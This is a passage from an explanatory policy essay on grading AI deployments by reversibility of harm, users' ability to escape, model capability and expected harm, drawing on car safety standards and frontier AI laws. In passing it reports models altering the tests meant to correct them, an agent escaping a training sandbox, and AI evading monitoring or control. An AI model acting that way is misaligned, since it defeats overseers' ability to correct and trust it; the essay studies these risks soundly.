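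The grade also depends on whether the driver is paying attention. Brewer and colleagues expected an attentive driver to correct many steering faults quickly, but they cited research suggesting that an inattentive driver may need about ten seconds to refocus on the road. At 30 metres a second, the car would travel 300 metres in that time. Because drivers had reportedly misused partly automated cars, the researchers assessed these cars twice, once with an attentive driver and once with an inattentive one.

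For fully driverless cars, they assumed that nobody could control the hazard, since some designs have no steering wheel or pedals and the passengers might be blind or never have learned to drive. The same steering hardware may therefore need a stricter design in a driverless car than in an ordinary one. This is a close precedent for grading an AI deployment by its users' ability to act.

The standard supports the weak form of the proposal better than the strong form, because it counts severity and exposure as well as people's ability to react. Reversibility has no separate rating and affects the result only through the severity of an injury.

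### An illustrative grid for AI

The grid below illustrates how reversibility and exit capacity could combine into four tiers, with Tier 4 the strictest. No regulator or standards body uses it. A person can get out alone if she would notice the harm and has enough time to stop it herself. She can get out with help if someone is actually available to stop the harm with her or for her.

| Reversibility of the harm | Can get out alone | Can get out with help | Cannot get out in time |
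|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Likely reversible | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Difficult to reverse | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Irreversible | 2 | 3 | 4 |

If people can easily get out, the tier for irreversible harm drops from 4 to 2, much as a car hazard's rating drops from D to B when the hazard is easy to control. The tier doesn't drop to 1 because people who can get out sometimes fail to. The grid leaves out trivial harms because otherwise every typo in an email would count as irreversible harm.

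Here is how one model might be placed in four uses:

| Use | Worst realistic harm | Reversibility | Exit capacity | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult's writing aid | Private information reaches the wrong person | Irreversible | Alone | 2 |
| Agent with payment rights | A large non-refundable purchase | Difficult to reverse | Not in time | 3 |
| Hospital triage | Emergency treatment comes too late | Irreversible | With help | 3 |
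| Teenager's companion | A suicidal crisis becomes fatal | Irreversible | Not in time | 4 |

The writing aid is in Tier 2 because nothing leaves the adult's computer until she has read the draft and pressed send. If she used it only for private notes and could restore earlier versions, it would drop to Tier 1. If it wrote letters in a language she can't read, she would need someone to check them, and it would rise to Tier 3.

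The agent with payment rights is in Tier 3 because it completes a purchase before its owner knows about it. If it needed her approval for each purchase, she could stop a mistake herself, and it would drop to Tier 2. If it could also send her savings to a stranger in an irreversible transfer, it would rise to Tier 4.

The triage tool is in Tier 3 as long as a nurse sees each patient and has time to overrule it. When the nurses are too busy to check its rankings, it belongs in Tier 4. If the hospital used it only for minor complaints, where a mistake usually means a longer wait, it would drop to Tier 2.

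The companion is in Tier 4 because the rating has to cover a teenager whose family doesn't know she uses it. It could move to Tier 3 if trained staff reviewed signs of a crisis at any hour and could reach an adult able to step in. The operator would have to show that the staff and the adult can act in time.

If the worst rating alone decided the tier, all four uses would be in Tier 4, and readers couldn't tell from the tiers which needs more protection. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) also separates uses of the same model. It proposes sorting agents by how independently they act, how reversible their actions are and how far harm could spread. An agent that makes irreversible payments with little review would then be in a different tier from one that drafts internal memos.

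The grid's main flaw is that it ignores the size of a harm once the harm is serious enough to count, so it treats a lost hotel payment like a missed emergency. The car standard avoids this by rating severity separately. Adding three severity levels to the AI grid would produce 36 cells, which is still manageable, and most regulators would probably want to add them.

### Matching protections to the missing ability

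Each tier could add protections to those of the tier below:

- **Tier 1:** The operator tells people that they are dealing with AI and whom to contact about a mistake.
- **Tier 2:** People get a clear warning before the harm occurs, and stopping the system is as easy as starting it.
- **Tier 3:** A trained person has the time and authority to stop the harm before it is complete.
- **Tier 4:** The operator removes the power or feature that causes the harm, or doesn't deploy the system.

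Starace and colleagues also make their safeguards cumulative, so a riskier project keeps the basic protections and adds more advanced ones.

The tier shows how much protection people need, and the cell shows what kind. Suppose a bank's fraud system wrongly freezes a customer's card for an hour. She can't prevent it, but the bank can fully reverse it, so the system is in Tier 2. A warning wouldn't help her much; she needs the bank to unfreeze the card quickly, preferably without waiting for her to call. A writing aid used by an adult is in the same tier, but that user needs a chance to review the draft carefully before it goes out.

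At Tier 3, the helper has to be able to change the outcome. A nurse who can see the tool's ranking but can't alter it isn't a safeguard, and neither is a moderator who reads a teenager's messages the next morning.

Two weak safeguards can sometimes replace a strong one, but only if they don't fail together. The car standard lets engineers split a strict requirement between redundant parts, each with a lower grade, if the parts are sufficiently independent. An appeal to the official who made the original decision would not be independent enough, and neither would a backup on the same storage volume as the live data, as in the PocketOS case.

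### Why review and undo cannot replace prevention

Nagaraj and Lee prove that only prevention works against irreversible harm, which supports having a separate Tier 4. The two Federal Reserve economists, writing in a personal capacity, illustrate the result with a group of customer-service agents that can move money.

In the example, the operator wants the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions to stay below $2,500. In the worst attack scenario they consider, about 0.59% of sessions include a catastrophic transfer that nobody can recall, and each of these transfers costs at least $50,000. If review and reversal eliminate every other loss, the catastrophic sessions still make up 59% of the worst 1%. The average loss in that group is therefore at least:

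$50,000 × (0.0059 ÷ 0.01) ≈ $30,000

This is 12 times the operator's limit, and spending more on review or reversal can't reduce it. The simulated figure was higher, about $148,000, because many of the catastrophic transfers were much larger than $50,000. To stay within its limits, the operator had to make about 99% of the catastrophic actions impossible.

The proof's most important assumption is that reviewers can't block the catastrophic action and that only prevention reduces it. Given that assumption, the conclusion is close to true by definition. The useful part is the arithmetic, which lets an operator reject an unsafe design before building it. The operator must also set its limit on the average of the worst cases, because the catastrophes happen in fewer than 1% of sessions and a limit on the 99th-percentile loss could miss them.

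Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the result weakens if reviewers can sometimes block the action. If reviewers stop 90% of the catastrophic transfers, the minimum falls to about $3,000, which is still too high. At 95% it falls to about $1,500, so the formula no longer rules the design out. But with the larger losses in the simulation, reviewers would have to stop more than 98%. An approval step before each payment can therefore count as prevention only to the extent that the approver stops bad payments.

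Even a low failure rate can produce many failures over enough sessions. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, about 66 irreversible catastrophes per 100,000 sessions still occurred with review in place. At that rate, an operator with a million sessions a year would have about 660. All these numbers are illustrative, not estimates from real deployments.

They advise withholding the dangerous permission from the agent, or sending irreversible actions through a separate non-AI route with its own authorisation. If the traveller gave her booking agent a card with a $600 limit and no access to her bank account, it could still book the wrong room but couldn't empty her savings.

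Prevention is harder for the teenager's companion chatbot because no operator can list every sentence that might make a suicidal crisis worse, whereas a bank can block one type of transfer. The operator can remove features such as romantic roleplay and appeals to secrecy. If testing shows that dangerous conversations still occur, the remaining option is to end open-ended chats with minors, as Character.AI did.

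### How operators end up in the wrong tier

A lower tier costs operators less, so they have a reason to rate their users as more able to recover than they are. A company might describe its chatbot as a homework helper for students with attentive parents, when many of the students talk to it alone at 2 a.m. The company's usage records would contain evidence of this. Brewer and colleagues dealt with the same problem in cars by grading foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. An AI operator should rate the people who actually use the system, including those its terms of service exclude.

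An operator can also lower its tier by turning vulnerable people away, as some care-home owners did when they moved residents out before inspections. Some exclusions are sensible, such as keeping children out of an app that sells simulated romance. But if a bank stops offering its payment agent to customers over 75, those customers lose a service that may help them more than anyone else. A sudden fall in the number of older or disabled users after a new rule takes effect would be a warning sign. Regulators could ask operators to report whom they turned away and what alternative those people have.

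Standards can leave people out too. ISO 26262 doesn't cover special systems designed for drivers with disabilities, although other standards can apply to them.

Another mistake is to give credit for an appeal process that people don't use. A Medicare Advantage insurer, for example, couldn't fairly claim that its patients "can get out with help", because so few of them appeal. A high success rate among those few is a warning sign that many who didn't appeal may also have been wrongly denied.

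Operators may also rely on a remedy that the system can disable. Starace and colleagues gave one project the worst score for reversibility because its models had learned to alter the tests that developers would use to correct them. A deployed agent with permission to delete its own activity logs would present an equivalent problem, so a rater should treat any remedy that depends on those logs as unavailable.

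*SAFARI* (2026) tested language models on rating car hazards and found that they did it badly. GPT-5.5 had the best score for the final grade, 0.261 on a measure where 1 is perfect. A simple set of fixed rules scored 0.171, beating 5 of the 18 model set-ups, and on controllability the rules beat 13 of the 18. Newer models may do better, but an operator should compare a model's ratings with those of trained people before using the model's to set a tier.

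### Checking the tier against what happens

The most direct way to check whether people can recover is to have testers try it. For a benefit system, testers could receive a mock refusal and try to reverse it using only the help that claimants have. They should do this without warning staff and at the hours when help is scarcest, just as fire marshals held unannounced night drills in care homes.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar check for driverless vehicles. Since no driver can take over, the vehicle needs a fallback, such as pulling over safely. The fallback would be rated twice on a four-class scale, first as designed and then as it performs in tests. For example, a vehicle designed to stop on the shoulder may fail if the shoulder is blocked or glare interferes with its sensors. If the tested rating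 is one class worse than the design rating, the maker must qualify its claim about the fallback, test further or restrict where the vehicle drives. If it is two or more classes worse, the claim is invalid unless the design or the driving conditions change.

An AI operator could compare the exit as designed with the exit as tested in the same way. For the woman waiting for nursing care, it would rate the full six days until her admission instead of the 72-hour appeal. Under Shinde and colleagues' approach, the operator would separately record how long the system takes to detect the problem, begin the fallback and reach safety. For an appeal, these separate times would show whether patients lose time because they don't notice the error or because the insurer is slow.

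Shinde and colleagues base the rating on the low end of the confidence interval because a few successful tests are weak evidence that an exit is reliable. If an exit works in all of 10 independent tests, the operator can be 95% confident only that it works at least 74% of the time. After 30 successes in 30 tests, that figure rises to about 90%. If the harm can be fatal, even 30 tests may be far too few.

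Operators should also measure how long real reversals take, and they shouldn't rely on the average. Suppose families can manage for a week without benefits, and a benefits office corrects 90 of 100 wrongful suspensions in one day and the other 10 in 30 days. The average is 3.9 days, which is within the week, but 10 families wait more than three weeks past their limit. The rating should depend on how many people recover before their own deadline.

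A tier also needs an expiry date. Starace and colleagues admit that their scheme doesn't define which outside changes should trigger a new classification. For AI deployments, some triggers are fairly clear:

- The users change, for example when teenagers adopt a tool made for adults.
- The system gains a power, such as sending messages or spending money.
- Help disappears, for example when a hospital cuts its night staff.
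- A rehearsal or a real case takes longer than the rating assumed.

The operator should reclassify the system before giving it a new power, because an irreversible mistake could happen on the first day. The operator can't always foresee a change in who uses the system, so it has to watch for one and apply the stricter protections while it investigates.

Nagaraj and Lee add another trigger, a new version of the underlying model. An update from the supplier can change how often an agent acts harmfully, how easily anyone can reverse the damage, and how far the damage spreads, even if the operator changes nothing else.

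## What model capability predicts that recovery does not

The illustrative grid puts an adult's writing aid in Tier 2, however capable its model, because the user reads each draft before anything leaves her computer. But suppose a customer who wants to release a dangerous virus in a city uses the aid to ask laboratory questions. If the model is capable enough to answer them well, its answers endanger the people of that city, who have never heard of the product.

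### Harm to bystanders

These bystanders are also affected persons, and they are worse off than the teenager or the patients. They have no account to close or decision to appeal, and their first sign of trouble may be an illness. A rater who counts them will find that the harm is irreversible and that they cannot get out in time, so the writing aid belongs in Tier 4.

The same reasoning puts every chatbot in Tier 4. The attacker could ask a much weaker model the same questions and get confident but wrong answers. An attack would then be unlikely, but if one did follow, its victims would be just as unable to escape or recover, so the two models get the same rating. A regulator who applied this reasoning literally would have to ban or severely restrict nearly every general-purpose model.

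Whether the attack is realistic depends on whether the model could help someone carry it out, and a rater can't learn that by studying the victims. A defender of recovery-based tiers can reply that only realistic harms count, as in the grid, but applying that rule still requires assessing the model's capability.

Suppose one group a year attempts an attack that would kill 10,000 people, and without AI it would have a 1% chance of success. A weak model raises that chance to 1.001%, and a capable one raises it to 3%. The weak model adds 0.1 expected deaths a year, and the capable one adds 200, which is 2,000 times as many. Reversibility and exit capacity are the same in both cases, so the strong form of the proposal, which ignores the model, wrongly puts them in the same class.

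The ability to recover still affects how bad such an attack would be. If cases of a disease double every four days, there are eight times as many after 12 days as at the start, and 64 times as many after 24 days. A city with good disease surveillance would notice the outbreak sooner, so it has more exit capacity than one without it. But a developer that offers a model worldwide can't choose which city is attacked, so it has to plan for a badly prepared one.

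*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) also mentions a more speculative danger, that an AI system might evade human control and cause large-scale harm on its own. In that case everybody is a bystander, and exit capacity itself depends on the model's abilities. People can shut down a misbehaving system if they notice in time, but they are less likely to notice if the model is good at hiding its behaviour.

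### What a developer can find out before release

A recovery rating depends on whom a specific deployment affects and what the AI has the power to do in it, but a developer has to make some of its most important decisions before any deployment exists. Koessler and colleagues argue that much of the risk to public safety comes from a small number of choices, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. A capability test can inform the release decision while the model is still inside the company.

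A model could also cause harm before any customer has used it. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox, an enclosed computing environment meant to isolate it from other systems. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the pause had "a real competitive cost". A regime that began with deployment would have had nothing to classify at that point.

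A developer also has to decide whether to release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, before each use can be rated. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own computers, and the developer can't delete the copies. In the earlier arithmetic, the option to withdraw a system that proves harmful raised the value of deploying it from 5 to 11. A developer that releases weights gives up that option for every use, including those it didn't foresee.

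A recovery rating would correctly classify any release of model weights as irreversible. Publishing the weights of a small model that sorts photographs is just as irreversible as publishing those of a model that can design a pathogen, so the developer still needs evidence about capability to know which release is dangerous.

There is also a practical argument for classifying by capability. One developer may supply the same model to thousands of businesses with different uses. If the model will help with a pathogen, an attacker can try a writing aid, then a tutoring app, then a shopping assistant. Each operator could block requests outside its own subject, but the attacker needs only one of them to do it badly. A safeguard in the model itself protects all of these deployments, and a regulator can inspect a dozen developers more easily than thousands of their customers.

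### Where laws draw the line

The EU and several American states use training compute or company size to identify the developers that must take extra care. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the state duties below.

| Law | Who has the duties | Some of the duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 operations to train | Stricter requirements for models with systemic risk |
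| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
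| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Large frontier developers | Pay for an independent audit every year from 2028 |

The compute threshold in California's law, as enacted in 2025, is ten times the EU's, so a model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train would be presumed risky under EU law but fall below California's threshold. The revenue threshold measures neither a model's ability nor whether people can recover. It spares small companies the cost of compliance, including any that have a dangerous model.

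These laws leave much of the detail to developers. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company safety frameworks served as a foundation for the California, New York and EU rules. Anthropic's first framework, in 2023, defined capability levels and the protections each required. The company promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level before the protections were ready.

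Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026. In the version that took effect in July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the main text covers a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside review, and the notes on the old levels are in an appendix. This suggests a move from fixed capability levels towards written judgements about risk.

OpenAI still uses named thresholds. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time it had given any model that rating. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. The rating required OpenAI to add stronger safeguards. An attacker might use such a model to lock a hospital's records, and the hospital has no say in who uses the model, so a rule based on the model protects the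 hospital in a way that rating OpenAI's customers could not.

### Recovery inside OpenAI's framework

OpenAI also uses something close to recovery to decide which abilities to track. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria: the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The Decoder notes that an ability must meet all five. The three tracked areas are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

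OpenAI's last criterion, that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable, closely matches the two halves of a recovery-based tier. People have no time to escape an instantaneous harm, and nobody can restore them after an irremediable one. But OpenAI requires only one of the two, and it applies the criterion to kinds of ability rather than to particular users. It uses recovery to help choose which abilities to test for, and it uses the test results to decide when it must add protections.

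This criterion may not last. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework by August, after Astra had come close to the critical threshold for cybersecurity. When OpenAI rated Astra in September, it still linked to the 2025 announcement that contains the five criteria, which is decent evidence that the criterion survived until then, but not that the new version will include it.

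A company can also change what happens once a model crosses the threshold. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. A second dangerous model does add less danger than the first if attackers can already use the first, but each new supplier gives them another set of safeguards to try. Caputo and colleagues point out that most discussion concerns one company's procedures, while society bears the combined risk from all of them. If ten companies each create an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of a disaster every year, the combined chance is about 1 in 10,000, even though no company has exceeded its own limit.

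### Ability is a poor guide to harm, and compute a poor guide to ability

Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can count or even predict it before training is finished. But Koessler and colleagues call it a very imperfect proxy for risk and would use it only as an initial filter to pick out models that need a closer look.

One reason is that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, as Epoch AI explains. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 2 × 10^25 operations to train this year would take about 7 × 10^24 next year, which is below the EU's line. It would be just as able to help an attacker, but the legal presumption would no longer apply to it.

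Tests of ability avoid this problem, but they become less useful as models improve. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, was hard for the best models in 2020, when GPT-3 scored 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and the next two years brought smaller gains, to 88.7% with GPT-4o and then 90.2% with GPT-4.1. Understanding AI notes that scores much above 93% are impossible without cheating, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. For years, no model would have reached a threshold of 90% on this exam, and then almost every new frontier model would have. Tests for dangerous abilities can also become too easy, so whoever sets the threshold has to keep writing harder ones.

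Caputo and colleagues warn that models have "jagged" profiles, meaning they can be excellent at one task and poor at a similar one. A model with a middling average score in biology could therefore be unusually good at the step attackers find hardest.

Even a perfect test of a model's ability would leave out much of what determines harm. The man using the writing aid also needs equipment, materials and some skill, and he has to avoid the police. Caputo and colleagues therefore want risk assessments to include what malicious people can already do and the conditions they face. Caputo and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes supply some of this information, because an AI company is badly placed to know it.

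### The argument over perplexity

In late 2026 the leading companies began debating a different measure of capability. On November 22 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. He also published OpenAI's results, although they would help competitors see where the company stood.

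Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The text is cut into words or pieces of words, and the model gives each possible next piece a probability. If *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, then:

loss = the average of −ln *p*  
perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives each piece that actually appears a probability of one in eight, its loss is about 2.08 and its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely pieces. A better model has a lower perplexity.

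Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin notes that the proposal did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

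On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's figures in return, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed shared measures but identified three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. A Chinese news report summarises these drawbacks (凤凰网, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026).

First, loss covers only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

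Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the measure by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. He worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

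OpenAI's figures support the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The figures are somewhat uncertain because the two models divide text differently and OpenAI had little unseen text to test on.

Mowshowitz adds that different ways of dividing text make it hard to compare companies. Suppose one model divides a sentence into ten pieces and gives each a probability of one in four, while another divides it into five and gives each one in sixteen. Both give the whole sentence the same probability, about one in a million, but their perplexities are 4 and 16. Companies can correct for this by measuring loss per character, but differences in training data are harder to correct for.

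Kaplan's first objection rules out perplexity as the only measure. He would add three more: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) similarly thinks that monitoring and AI's share of the work of building new models deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

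The two companies are closer on monitoring than on perplexity. Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is exit capacity for society as a whole, because people who can't see what a model is doing can't stop it in time. But all of these measures describe a model and the experts who oversee it, so none of them would change if a company sold that model as a friend to 14-year-olds.

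### The teenager's companion under a capability threshold

Suppose capability thresholds were the only rules. A start-up whose companion app runs on a cheap model below every threshold in the table would have no extra duties, even if a lonely teenager came to depend on the app. A much larger company whose powerful model helps engineers check bridge designs would have many, although an engineer reviews every result.

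The laws' definitions of serious harm wouldn't cover the teenager either. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If 60 teenagers died in 60 different homes over a year, their deaths would probably count as 60 separate incidents, each far below the threshold. The fire code committee had the same difficulty in 1914 with fires that each killed only a few people.

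Lowering the threshold would be a clumsy solution. Suppose regulators lower it far enough to include 1,000 more products, 30 of which are companion chatbots for teenagers. The other 970 would have to meet requirements designed for dangerous models, and those requirements might do little for the teenagers, because an audit for biological weapons risk doesn't check whether a chatbot makes a child feel guilty for saying goodbye.

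Companies could test models directly for manipulation. Fortune reported that in 2025 OpenAI chose to handle manipulation risks mainly through its terms of service and by monitoring use. By May 2026 OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers compliance with Californian and EU rules, included harmful manipulation among its risk areas. Testing could be useful because a more persuasive model might be harder to leave. But a more capable model might also be better at recognising a suicidal crisis, so it isn't obvious that the risk to a teenager rises with capability. The risk depends more on what the company designed the companion to do and on who would notice that the teenager was in trouble.

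Capability-only tiers therefore fail on the companion because they don't account for the user. This failure is as clear as the one on the attack, where the strong form of recovery-based tiers doesn't account for the model.

### Setting tiers by expected harm

Expected harm accounts for both model capability and people's ability to recover, because the likelihood of a harm depends partly on the model and its severity depends partly on whether people can recover. Caputo and colleagues base their tiers on expected harm, building on earlier work by Koessler and colleagues.

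Other industries set numerical limits on risk. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Engineers in these industries have long records of failures and physical models of how failures happen. AI companies have neither for a pathogen attack, so their estimates are unreliable.

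Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise in which companies would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work backwards to the capability level at which a model would exceed that risk. In daily practice, companies would rely mainly on the capability threshold because it is easier to test.

The calculation might look like this. Suppose regulators decide that a model may add at most a 1-in-100,000 chance a year of a successful attack. They estimate a 1-in-100 chance each year that someone tries to use the model for one, and the company's safeguards fail 10% of the time. If *u* is how much the model's help increases the chance that an attempt succeeds, the limit is:

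0.01 × 0.1 × *u* ≤ 0.00001

so *u* can be at most 0.01, or one percentage point. The company would then look for test results that indicate help of that size and set its capability threshold there.

If the company releases the weights, attackers can remove the safeguards, so the 10% becomes 100% and *u* can be at most 0.1 percentage points. The same model might be acceptable as a hosted service and unacceptable as a download. This is one way reversibility can affect a capability threshold without a separate rating of the city's residents.

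The method can cover the companion too. Suppose a million teenagers use it and it contributes to the death of one user in 200,000 each year, which is five deaths. If trained staff could step in quickly enough to prevent four of them, the expected number would fall to one, so greater exit capacity lowers the estimate. But nobody knows the actual rate, and the company with the best data has the most to gain from a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues recognise this incentive and recommend that estimates inform decisions without determining them.

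Caputo and colleagues would have companies first classify a system before pretraining, using its predicted capabilities, and repeat the classification until after deployment. They consider cybersecurity a good place to start because it already has systems for reporting incidents and because small attacks should appear before large ones. Records of those attacks would gradually replace guesses. Nobody can wait for small pathogen attacks to provide similar records, so capability tests will probably remain important for that risk.

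A total also may not show who bears the harm. Five deaths among adults who knowingly took a risk count the same as five among children who didn't understand it. Koessler and colleagues accept that risk limits tend to favour general welfare, but point out that the people who set them can include other principles. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits for vulnerable groups who would struggle to get away, such as those in schools, hospitals and prisons, even though the chance of an explosion is the same whoever is nearby.
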